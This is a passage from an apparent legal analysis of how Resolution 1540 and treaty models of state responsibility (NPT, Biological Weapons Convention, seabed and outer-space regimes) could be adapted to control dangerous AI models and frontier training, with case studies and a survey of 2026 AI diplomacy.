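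Participation in the Committee's other work is voluntary and uneven. At a Council meeting in August 2025, the United Nations recorded that 48 states had submitted national plans for carrying out the resolution and that 24 had made 33 requests for assistance. The expert group had vacancies. By June 2026, 157 states had named an official as their point of contact, according to *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), but having a contact does not guarantee much activity. A 2020 survey reached 105 of the 123 officials then listed, and only 34 replied. Many of them said they had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

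### The Council as legislature

The main objection in 2004 was that the Security Council's fifteen members had made law for all states. India's representative accused the Council of assuming wider legislative powers and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Most delegations that spoke supported the resolution's aims, but most also had reservations about the procedure. Some wanted a treaty that all states could negotiate. Supporters of the resolution replied that treaty talks could take years and the threat was urgent.

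Lawyers also questioned whether the Council had exceeded its powers. The Charter gives it only an advisory role on the general regulation of armaments, and in *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that states are bound only by the limits on armaments that they have accepted. Some also argue that the Council may use Chapter VII only against a specific threat.

Ahlström finds none of this decisive. The requirement of a specific situation comes from the Council's earlier practice, not from the Charter's wording, which leaves the Council considerable discretion to decide what threatens peace. Article 41's list of non-military measures is also open-ended. Resolution 1540 controls private persons and trade, not the size of national armed forces, so the passage in *Nicaragua* does not clearly apply. Ahlström suggests that the best test of whether states accepted the resolution is how far they carried it out.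 By that test, the 185 reports and the unanimous renewal in 2022 weaken the legal objection considerably, though they do not settle whether this is a good way to make law.

Another objection was that the five permanent members, the recognized nuclear powers, had drafted a text that left their own arsenals untouched. Norway argued that destroying stockpiles was the best guarantee against weapons reaching the wrong hands, and South Africa made a similar argument in 2007.

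Pakistan feared that states might later cite a Chapter VII resolution to justify the use of force. The British representative replied that the text authorized no enforcement action and that any such action "would require a new Council decision". The United States and Germany gave similar assurances. These assurances helped win support, but they also confirmed that a state that breached the resolution would face no automatic consequence.

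### Vague duties and no verdicts

Countries differ over what counts as an "appropriate" or "effective" law. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical guide, but the Committee never produced one. The expert group is not allowed to approach a government on its own initiative or advise it directly on how best to carry out the resolution. In a 2007 Council debate, Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might allow actions contrary to the Charter.

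The flexible wording does have advantages, since a country with a large chemical industry needs different controls from a small island with a busy port. According to the Stimson Center's case study, exchanging model laws and good practices has also helped states develop a common understanding of the two words. Germany has held conferences since 2011 to involve industry in carrying out the resolution.

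Paper compliance is a harder problem, because a state can pass a statute, report it and never prosecute anyone. Several governments have also said that reporting is a burden for small states. Because the resolution gives all its requirements equal weight, the Committee cannot advise a poor country to secure its port before it regulates brokers. Defenders point out that writing the reports forces foreign, trade, finance and health ministries to work together. That cooperation is useful, but it does not show whether inspectors visit factories.

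The Committee also has no power to find that a state has breached the resolution. In 2022 Britain and the United States complained that one Council member had blocked improvements to the Committee's work. Britain said these included stronger support on financing. Russia's representative argued that the Committee owed its success to its respect for all states. The Committee's cooperative approach may well explain why so many governments have reported, since some would probably send less information to a body that could condemn them.

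A state that has passed no law is in breach of the resolution under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, even if the Committee never mentions it. But another government would have to make that accusation itself, without an official finding to support it.

### Whether the resolution already covers AI

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. Punzi accepts that the resolution already covers autonomous systems designed to deliver such weapons, because its definition of "means of delivery" includes unmanned systems. But she believes it excludes dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

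The exclusion is probably narrower than Punzi suggests. The resolution's controls apply to "related materials", which the UN Security Council defined to include technology that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons, if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as including dual-use goods. The main obstacle is that an AI model has to be on a list. If a state put a model capable of designing pathogens on its national list, paragraph 3 would arguably oblige it to secure the model and control its export. Whether other states would have to do the same is unclear because, as Ahlström points out, the resolution does not specify whose national list counts.

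Paragraph 2 already covers some misuse of AI models. It requires every state to make it a crime for a private person to develop a biological weapon, with or without a model, or to assist in developing one. This would cover a company that knowingly helped. The resolution leaves to national law the harder case of a company that did not know someone was using its model to develop a weapon.

Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* mainly concerns AI-enabled weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological, such as the autonomous drones used in Libya. Nicolini suggests either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. A separate resolution seems safer, because amending Resolution 1540 would let Council members renegotiate duties that already bind all states.

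### Dangerous models as a thing to control

A resolution modelled on 1540 would fit best if it covered model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The table sets out what such a resolution might contain.

| Element | Resolution 1540 | A version for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to control | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, means of delivery, listed materials | Weights of models above an agreed level of danger |
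| People to restrain | Anyone without a state's lawful authority | Thieves, smugglers and unlicensed companies |
| Acts to prohibit | Making, acquiring, holding, moving, transferring or using the weapons, or helping | Stealing, buying, holding, publishing or transferring the weights without permission |
| Controls on lawful holders | Accounting, physical protection, export and finance controls | Records of copies, computer security, export licences, checks on customers |

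The first row would be the hardest to agree on. In 2004 the Council could borrow from treaties and export lists that governments had built over decades, and even then Pakistan objected to lists drawn up by groups it had not joined. There is no comparable list of dangerous models. A threshold based on training computation would be simple to write down, but a smaller model built with better methods might be more dangerous than a larger one. Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but states would have to agree on the tests and on who ran them.

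The controls would also work differently because, as Nicolini notes, AI models can be copied and leaked around the world at minimal cost, unlike fissile material or nerve agents. An inspector can discover that uranium is missing by weighing it, but a stolen model is still on its owner's computers. The controls would therefore have to rely on security for much of what accounting achieves with nuclear material. Companies also publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, and export controls can do little after that. The resolution would have to restrict publication itself, which governments that favour open models would resist.

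Theft by a government is a further gap. An intelligence officer who copies a model on official orders acts with a state's authority, at least under that state's own law, and may not count as a non-state actor. Paragraphs 1 and 2 would then not cover the theft, however dangerous the model was.

### Licensed firms and frontier training

Resolution 1540 is based on the assumption that some holders are legitimate and the danger comes from everyone else. That assumption does not suit frontier training (the development of the most capable models), where the danger may come from a well-known company working with its government's full approval.

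Suppose a Security Council resolution used Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor and required every state to prohibit such actors from training above the cap of 10^26 operations. If State B's law required a licence and the invented Firm F hid the size of its run, F would be a non-state actor, and B would have to show that its law was effective and enforced. If B had licensed all 3 × 10^26 operations, F would have acted under lawful authority and B would have breached nothing, so any government could exempt its whole industry by issuing licences.

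If B had no licensing system, F's run would be legal but unauthorized, and it is unclear whether F would count as a non-state actor under the definition. B might still be in breach for having no law against unauthorized runs.

To make a cap work, the Council would have to limit what states themselves may authorize. Resolution 1540 sets no comparable limit on weapons, because it leaves states' own programmes to the treaties.

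### The veto

A Council resolution of this kind needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, could each block one. They could also shape the text before anyone else saw it. According to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), the 2004 text began as a broader initiative against proliferation and became a more focused code that the permanent members could accept.

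They gave up little by accepting it, since none of them wanted smugglers or terrorists to have these weapons. A resolution against the theft and smuggling of dangerous models might attract similar support. A cap on training would require the United States and China to restrain their own companies, and President Trump's dismissal of the safety warnings makes that less likely. The Council is therefore more likely to adopt rules against thieves and smugglers than limits on the companies that build the models.

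If every penalty required a new Council decision, as it does under Resolution 1540, a permanent member could also veto enforcement against itself or an ally. However, a resolution with no end date would be hard to undo, because any permanent member could veto its repeal.

### What the Council has done on AI

The Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, when the UN Secretary-General warned about the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. South Korea convened another high-level debate in September 2025, at which developing countries said they feared being left behind. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work. The statement took no position on how to govern AI and, coming from only four members, does not bind anyone. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson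 Center attributes its careful language to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

In its 2016 and 2022 resolutions on 1540, the Council expressed concern that states and non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation, but it did not add AI to the definitions. States that want AI added can raise this in the comprehensive review due before December 2027. The Committee has already begun to update its matrices for that review.

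## How treaties make states answer for private activity

The Security Council imposed Resolution 1540 on every UN member, but governments negotiating a treaty can decide how far each will answer for its companies. Article 55 of the ILC Articles allows this by stating that the general rules "do not apply where and to the extent that" special rules govern the same matter. A treaty can therefore replace a single rule, such as the rule on attribution, and leave the others in force.

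A special rule can narrow a state's responsibility as well as widen it. For example, the general rules attribute a region's conduct to the state, but some treaties contain a federal clause that limits the central government's obligations in matters its regions control.

Special rules that widen attribution are rare. Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, looked for them in the laws of war, the law on the use of force and European human rights law. He found few, all controversial, and thought most of the candidates could be explained in other ways. He concluded that there may be none at all if courts insist on the ICJ's condition that a special rule must be "clearly expressed". He also found it hard to justify having a special rule for terrorism, say, but not for genocide. Negotiators who wanted one for AI would have to explain why AI should have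 its own rule.

Most treaties avoid the problem of attributing private conduct to the state by giving the state a duty of its own. Treaty wordings range roughly from a ban on state conduct alone to a duty to pay for private damage no matter how careful the state was.

### A ban on states alone

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party without nuclear weapons undertakes "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons". The promise covers the state's own conduct. If a private group built a bomb without official help, the general rules would not attribute its work to the state, so the state would not have broken this promise.

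The gap probably looked small in 1968, when few people expected anyone but a government to build a nuclear weapon. The treaty also narrows the gap by requiring inspections of nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever holds it.

### A duty to prohibit and prevent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 begins with a similar ban on states. Article IV also requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the same activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

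Like Resolution 1540, the Convention requires a state to have a law whether or not anyone has tried to make a weapon. Its duty to prevent probably requires only effort, because the text refers to the measures a state takes. An accuser could reply that if those measures failed, the state cannot have taken all the "necessary" ones, and the Convention has no court or inspectorate to settle the argument.

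The Convention also sets no deadline for the law and lets each party follow its own constitutional processes. The United States joined in 1975 but did not pass a specific criminal statute on biological weapons until 1990.

In 1993, eleven years after Japan joined the Biological Weapons Convention, members of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that later attacked Tokyo with nerve agents, sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in the city. The strain was harmless. No government is known to have accused Japan of breaching Article IV, even after the sect's biological programme became public. This suggests that states don't treat a private violation as proof that a government breached its duty to prevent it, though the lack of casualties gave other governments little reason to complain.

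Article IV clearly covers the host state, where the work takes place. It less clearly covers a home state whose company works abroad, since "jurisdiction" could include power over companies based on their nationality or only power over places. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this by requiring each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world. But that clause covers only "natural persons", so it reaches a company's directors and not the company itself.

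### A duty to ensure

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known in law as the Area, has the most developed rules on supervising private firms. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Area's minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A company may explore for them only if it has a contract with the Authority and a state party sponsors it. Article 139 gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules.

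The Pacific island state of Nauru wanted to know what this phrase could cost it. In 2008 it had sponsored a company, Nauru Ocean Resources, assuming it could limit its own legal risk. In March 2010 it proposed asking for an advisory opinion, arguing that a state that allows mining on land usually risks only what it already has, whereas a poor state that sponsors seabed mining might lose "more than it actually has". The Authority's Council put three broader questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

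The Chamber treated "ensure" as a middle course. It thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state. A sponsoring state must therefore "exercise best possible efforts" to make its contractor comply, without guaranteeing that it will. The French and Spanish texts supported this reading, because their verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, express diligence more plainly than "ensure" does.

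**What the sponsor must do.** The state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures that make the contractor's obligations enforceable. These measures must stay in force as long as the contract lasts, and they must also cover obligations that continue after exploration ends. The state must keep them under review and may need a system for actively supervising the contractor. It can choose its own methods, but they must be "reasonably appropriate", and the Chamber can hear a complaint that a state acted unreasonably.

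A sponsoring state cannot satisfy the duty just by signing an agreement with the company. The Convention requires laws, and an agreement would give only the company rights against the state. The agreement might also be secret, in which case other states could not check whether the sponsor had met its duty. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, a government that relied only on private undertakings from its laboratories would fail to meet its duty for the same reasons.

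The Chamber also listed duties that a sponsoring state itself owes, besides its duty to make the contractor comply. The state must assist the Authority, take a precautionary approach, apply the best environmental practices and conduct environmental impact assessments. It must also make sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in its courts. If a contractor has not guaranteed that it can obey an emergency order, the state must secure that guarantee or help the Authority act instead.

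Nauru had hoped for special consideration for developing countries, but the Chamber held that the general duties of sponsorship apply equally to rich and poor states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape stricter supervision, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would multiply. Only some direct duties, including the duty to apply the precautionary approach, may vary with a state's capabilities. The seabed rules are stricter than the ICJ's climate opinion, in which the effort a state owes depends partly on its means. They differ because a company can choose its sponsor.

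A sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link, because the Chamber refused to presume it. The Chamber also rejected some participants' argument for strict liability. A state that took the necessary and appropriate measures owes nothing for its contractor's violation, but this exemption does not cover a breach of the state's direct duties. When several states sponsor the same company, a claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

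The contractor has its own liability for the actual damage caused by its wrongful acts. If it pays in full, the state has nothing left to pay. If it can't pay, there may be a **compensation gap**, in either of two situations:

- the state took all the measures it should have taken, but the contractor did damage and cannot cover it;
- the state failed in its duties, but the failure did not cause the damage.

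Some governments argued that the sponsor should then cover the shortfall. The Chamber held that the Convention does not allow for this residual liability, and that customary law does not establish it either, because it does not yet make states liable for damage when they have acted lawfully. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for victims instead.

The result gave Nauru much of the reassurance it wanted. A state can limit its liability by passing proper laws and enforcing them, but the victims then bear the risk that the company goes bankrupt. A sponsoring state that neglects its duties is in breach under customary law even before any damage occurs, although it owes no compensation under Article 139.

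*Due Diligence Obligations over State Economic Entities in International Investment Law* (Clement, 2025) finds similar wording in newer trade and investment agreements, which generally require a state to ensure that its state-owned banks, enterprises and other closely linked bodies comply with the treaty. A claimant then does not have to prove that the state directed those bodies. Clement sees this as a flexible way to deal with governments that might act through companies, since it does not make the state responsible for everything those companies do. He also reports that tribunals have struggled to interpret these clauses and reconcile them with the rules on attribution.

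### Responsibility for all national activities

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has the strongest wording on private conduct. Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out, and for "assuring" that these activities conform to the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

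This was a Cold War compromise. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed reserving space for states, while the United States wanted companies to take part. Governments eventually admitted companies on condition that states would answer for them. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds*, the drafters took Article VI almost verbatim from a Soviet draft. The American draft had no such provision, but the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet one with a change of wording.

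Lawyers disagree about the scope of Article VI. On the wider reading, it is a special rule of attribution, so a company's space activity counts as its government's own. *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*, a Just Security article by a member of the Royal Air Force's legal branch, takes this view and calls Article VI exceptional for that reason. On the narrower reading, Article VI only requires states to prevent violations by regulating companies and enforcing the rules diligently, much like the seabed duty to ensure.

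The text of Article VI favours the wider reading. It makes states responsible for national activities "and for assuring" that they conform to the treaty, and the first part would add nothing if the clause contained only a duty of supervision. It also covers private activities alongside governmental ones. Supporters of the narrower reading can point out that the article never says that private conduct "shall be considered an act of the state", the formula in the ILC Articles. That omission could matter if a court insisted on the clarity that the ICJ required in *Bosnian Genocide*. Space law was not among the fields Milanovic examined, but Article VI is a better candidate for a special rule than a clause that merely says "ensure".

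Even on the wider reading, a wrongful act requires a breach as well as attribution. A private satellite puts its government in breach only if the launch or operation violates a rule that binds the state, and the treaty contains few detailed rules on satellites. The clause would have much more effect in a treaty with a numerical cap, because the state would be in breach whenever a private firm exceeded the cap.

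The treaty also does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State Party". Traditionally, national activities are those of a state's nationals. Some instead define them as any activities over which the state has jurisdiction, including through its territory, which could make several states responsible for the same launch. The second definition is more useful to a claimant when a company works in one country and has its seat in another, but it also gives each government more room to argue that supervision was the other's job.

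### Strict responsibility for damage

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes states liable for damage by objects they launch, but the United States doubted that a victim could obtain compensation through that article alone, so it proposed a separate treaty, which became the Liability Convention of 1972. Under Article II of the convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government does not have to prove carelessness or a breach of any rule. The launching state can escape liability only to the extent that the claimant, or those it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. A launching state that violated international law cannot use this defense.

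The Convention, however, requires fault for damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit. Satellite operators, unlike people on the ground, have chosen to run the risk.

A state becomes a launching state if it launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The last two grounds make the rule effective against private firms, because a state is liable for objects launched from its territory, whoever owns them. It is less clear whether a private customer's home state "procures" a launch. Many writers argue that Article VI makes the company's purchase the state's own, but the Netherlands has rejected this. If several states qualify as launching states, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. They can agree to divide the cost among themselves, as the United States and China did when China undertook to reimburse the United States for any sums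 it had to pay under the Convention.

The best-known claim concerned a government satellite, not a private one. On 24 January 1978 *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet military satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Canada spent months and almost 14 million Canadian dollars searching for the pieces, with American help. In January 1979 it claimed just over 6 million, leaving out expenses it would have had anyway, such as regular staff salaries.

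Canada relied on the Liability Convention and on general principles of international law. It did not have to prove negligence by Soviet engineers, but it had to explain why the clean-up counted as damage, since the Convention's definition covers only death, injury, harm to health and loss of or damage to property. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use. In a protocol of 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars in full and final settlement, without admitting liability.

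Under strict responsibility, Canada did not have to argue about fault, but it still waited more than three years and recovered about half of its claim. The two governments negotiated the sum, so the case produced no ruling on clean-up costs. The outcome shows that a powerful state will pay under such a rule, but the Soviet Union owned the satellite and could not blame a private operator.

The table compares the five wordings and applies each to the invented Firm F, which exceeded the cap on training computation. In each case, the treaty's cap uses that wording and F has forged its records well enough to deceive a competent regulator.

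| Wording | Example | When the state answers | Result for Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on states alone | NPT, Article II | The state acts itself, or general law attributes the private act to it | No state is in breach |
| Prohibit and prevent | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | The state has no law or makes too little effort to prevent violations | Probably no breach |
| Ensure | Law of the Sea Convention, Article 139 | The state's laws or supervision are inadequate | Probably no breach, and no compensation from the state |
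| Responsibility for national activities | Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | On the wider reading, a private activity violates the treaty | Breach on the wider reading, probably none on the narrower one |
| Strict responsibility for damage | Liability Convention, Article II | Damage occurs on the ground | The state pays if the model does damage, and owes nothing otherwise |

A rule like the Outer Space Treaty's would let other states complain about an unlawful training run before it harms anyone. A rule like the Liability Convention's would ensure that a party able to pay is liable after a disaster, but it wouldn't prohibit anything.

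### Swarm's satellites

In April 2017 the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses communications satellites, for permission to test four satellites called SpaceBEEs. Each was 10 centimetres square and 2.8 centimetres thick. The FCC refused on 12 December because it thought the American tracking network could not reliably follow such small satellites, which would make collisions harder to avoid.

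Swarm launched the satellites anyway. It hired an American broker, Spaceflight, which bought the launch from the commercial arm of India's space agency (Wagner 2018, *BEEs in Space*). On 12 January 2018 an Indian rocket put them into orbit, along with cargo from several other countries. It was the first known launch of private satellites without the required national authorization.

The FCC suspended a later licence it had granted Swarm, opened an investigation and warned other companies that launching without permission could lead to penalties. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted the unauthorized launch only after the agency had discovered it. The investigation also uncovered unauthorized tests with weather balloons and ground equipment. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay 900,000 dollars and follow a compliance plan for five years. By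 then the FCC had given it a licence for more satellites.

The Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) described the penalty as an expensive lesson for the company. But FCC commissioner O’Rielly (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O’Rielly*, thought it was probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad publicity to be more effective.

Swarm is an American company under American jurisdiction, so its launch was a national activity of the United States on either definition. On the wider reading of Article VI, the launch therefore counted as American conduct. That did not by itself mean the United States had breached the Outer Space Treaty. The Just Security article found no rule that the satellites had violated merely by being in orbit. The treaty requires "due regard" for other states' interests, and the FCC had authorized 128 even smaller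 spacecraft in 2014.

The United States could still have failed in its duty to authorize and supervise. An article in Just Security argued that it had not, because American law required a licence and the FCC had examined the application carefully enough to refuse it. The article held that finding a breach because the company ignored the refusal would read Article VI too literally. This argument is strong on authorization but weaker on continuing supervision. The satellites launched a month after the refusal, on the rocket Swarm had always intended to use. If officials knew which rocket that was, a message to the Indian space agency might have kept the satellites on the ground.

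No other government is known to have accused the United States of a breach. American officials treated the violation as Swarm's, and treated their own enforcement as part of carrying out the treaty. The FCC later used the case as an example of enforcement in an American presentation to the UN's subcommittee on space law. So even under a clause that may attribute private conduct to the state, governments reacted much as they would have under a duty of due diligence. This is weak evidence for the narrower reading, because the satellites did no damage and other states had little to gain from a dispute.

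India, by contrast, was a launching state because the launch used its territory and rocket. It would have been absolutely liable if the satellites had injured anyone on the ground, even though another country's regulator had refused the licence. The United States might have shared that liability as a state that procured the launch, or denied it on the Dutch view. A launch provider's government therefore has a financial reason to check whether the provider's foreign customers have their licences. If an AI treaty made host states liable for damage done by models trained in their data centres, they would have a similar reason to check those data centres' customers.

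### South Korea's uranium experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, that scientists at a state nuclear research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Uranium must be enriched before it can be used as the explosive in a bomb, although power stations use uranium enriched to lower levels. The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

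According to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists used only 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced only about 200 milligrams of enriched material. Enrichment averaged 10.2 per cent but reached 77 per cent, close to the level weapon designers want. Officials said that only the institute's president had authorized the experiments, which involved about 14 scientists.

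The inspectors also found older activities that South Korea had not declared. Scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium from irradiated fuel in 1982, and other laboratories had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. South Korea said its government had not known of or authorized any of this.

The explanation would have had little effect on attribution. The Independent reported that several IAEA diplomats described the scientists as government employees at a government-run facility. If the institute was a state organ, or was using public powers, its work was an act of the state even if its president exceeded his authority, as in the *Caire* case. If it was a separate, company-like body that did not have those powers, the government could have argued that the experiments were not acts of the state.

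The IAEA did not have to settle this, because South Korea had promised to report nuclear material. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA covers material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The agency's report therefore found that South Korea itself had failed to report the material, the experiments and the design of the facilities. It did not examine whether the government had taken reasonable care to find out what its scientists were doing. A duty to report whatever exists on a state's territory is close to an obligation of result, and not knowing about the material is at best a poor excuse for failing to report it.

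South Korea would also have found it hard to plead ignorance under a duty of effort. The agency asked to visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. When it admitted inspectors in March 2004, officials would not let them take samples and still said the laser programme used no nuclear material. South Korea was not obliged to accept the first two visits, because its agreement to wider inspections took effect only in February 2004. But two requests to see the same laboratory would have given a careful government reason to ask what had happened there.

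The plutonium experiment left even more warning signs. Inspectors had found suspicious particles in 1997 and raised them with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. In 1983 it had also reported the fuel to the agency as unirradiated waste, which was false. That report was the state's own act, whoever supplied the information.

On 26 November 2004 the agency's Board of Governors called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern". The chair also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued (IAEA 2004). The Board welcomed South Korea's corrections and cooperation, and it did not refer the case to the Security Council. The claim that scientists had acted alone may have made a lenient outcome easier to accept, but the Board did not give it as a reason, endorse it or treat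 it as a defence.

The same Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) contrasts the two cases, which the IAEA reported on in the same week of November 2004. It argues that South Korea had admitted to everything Iran was found to have done in breach of its safeguards agreement up to 2003, and that South Korea used 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal for enrichment while Iran used 8.

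The comparison is fair on the reporting duty, which both states had breached. But it overstates the South Korean work by counting at least ten enrichment experiments. The IAEA's figure of ten includes tests in which scientists only evaporated uranium or studied its spectrum, and South Korea declared three experiments that enriched it. Iran had also been building an industrial enrichment plant. Still, politics probably played a part, because South Korea was an American ally and Iran was not. The agreement's wording made both states answerable for what they had failed to report but left the consequences to the governments on the Board.

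## What an AI treaty could require states to do about firms

South Korea had to answer for its scientists' experiments because it had promised to report all its nuclear material. No government has made a comparable promise about training AI models. In the autumn of 2026 governments issued several joint texts on advanced AI, but none obliges a state to control a company. Detailed duties exist mainly in drafts by researchers and campaigners. States can also join a European convention, but it leaves most of the choice to each government.

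### Where diplomacy stands

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Both governments announced talks on AI after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. On 25 September the White House described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government published nearly the same sentences a day later, but replaced "SI" with "AI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's name for the technology.

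In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, but neither side explained which incidents would call for a warning, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

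The announcements look like political commitments. Even if they were binding, they would only require the two governments to talk and to set up a channel. A government can pass on only what it knows, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that American officials knew of the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI discovered it. The channel will be of little use for such cases unless national law requires companies to report them.

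Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi saying, more generally, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

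The understanding could be binding without a text, because international law does not require promises to be in writing. In *Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But a claimant would have to prove what the presidents promised and that they meant it to bind. That would be difficult because the two accounts differ and the governments have not defined a major military action or said how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if it is binding, the understanding concerns armed forces, which are state organs, and not commercial training. Bessent said the competition between the two countries would continue.

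A larger group of governments has asked for more. On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, summarized in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories want companies to be required to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. More than 30 countries now back the statement, according to *Look to the Skies*, in the UN Foundation's [Re]Group Playbook.

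France led a separate declaration, joined by Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere. Global News describes it as a non-binding communiqué on a common framework for managing risk, the responsibility of everyone in the industry, and "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control. One point is that states should develop legal frameworks to protect citizens in case of large-scale damage. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, agreed with the declaration's content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

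No text from this period is a treaty, though some governments want one. At the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a convention on AI and Singapore proposed a framework convention. A framework convention usually sets general aims and leaves precise duties to later protocols, so more states might sign Singapore's version, but it might require less of them. The Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A summit in Geneva is due the following month.

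An AI treaty faces large political obstacles. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, in an interview about Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, discussed a recent setback for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and why developing countries see the risks of AI differently from the few countries that build it.

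### A convention that lets each party choose

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires each party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

A party can do that either by applying the convention's principles and obligations directly to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration later. Negotiators needed this compromise because some governments, above all the United States, did not want a treaty that regulated private business.

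The convention therefore gives the state its own duty to regulate a company such as the invented Firm F, which works for no government. A party that did nothing about private AI would be in breach, but one that published voluntary guidance could argue that guidance was appropriate, and another government would have trouble proving otherwise.

The convention also excludes most of what a treaty on frontier training would cover. It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would normally not cover F's training run, but it might cover OpenAI's test in the Medicare case if opening non-public health files counts as potential interference with privacy. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national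 security.

### Drafts for a stricter treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. In November 2025 its staff published a draft agreement to prevent this and condensed it in MIRI's *Summary*. The draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors runs above 10^22. Each party would commit not to carry out a prohibited run or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so.

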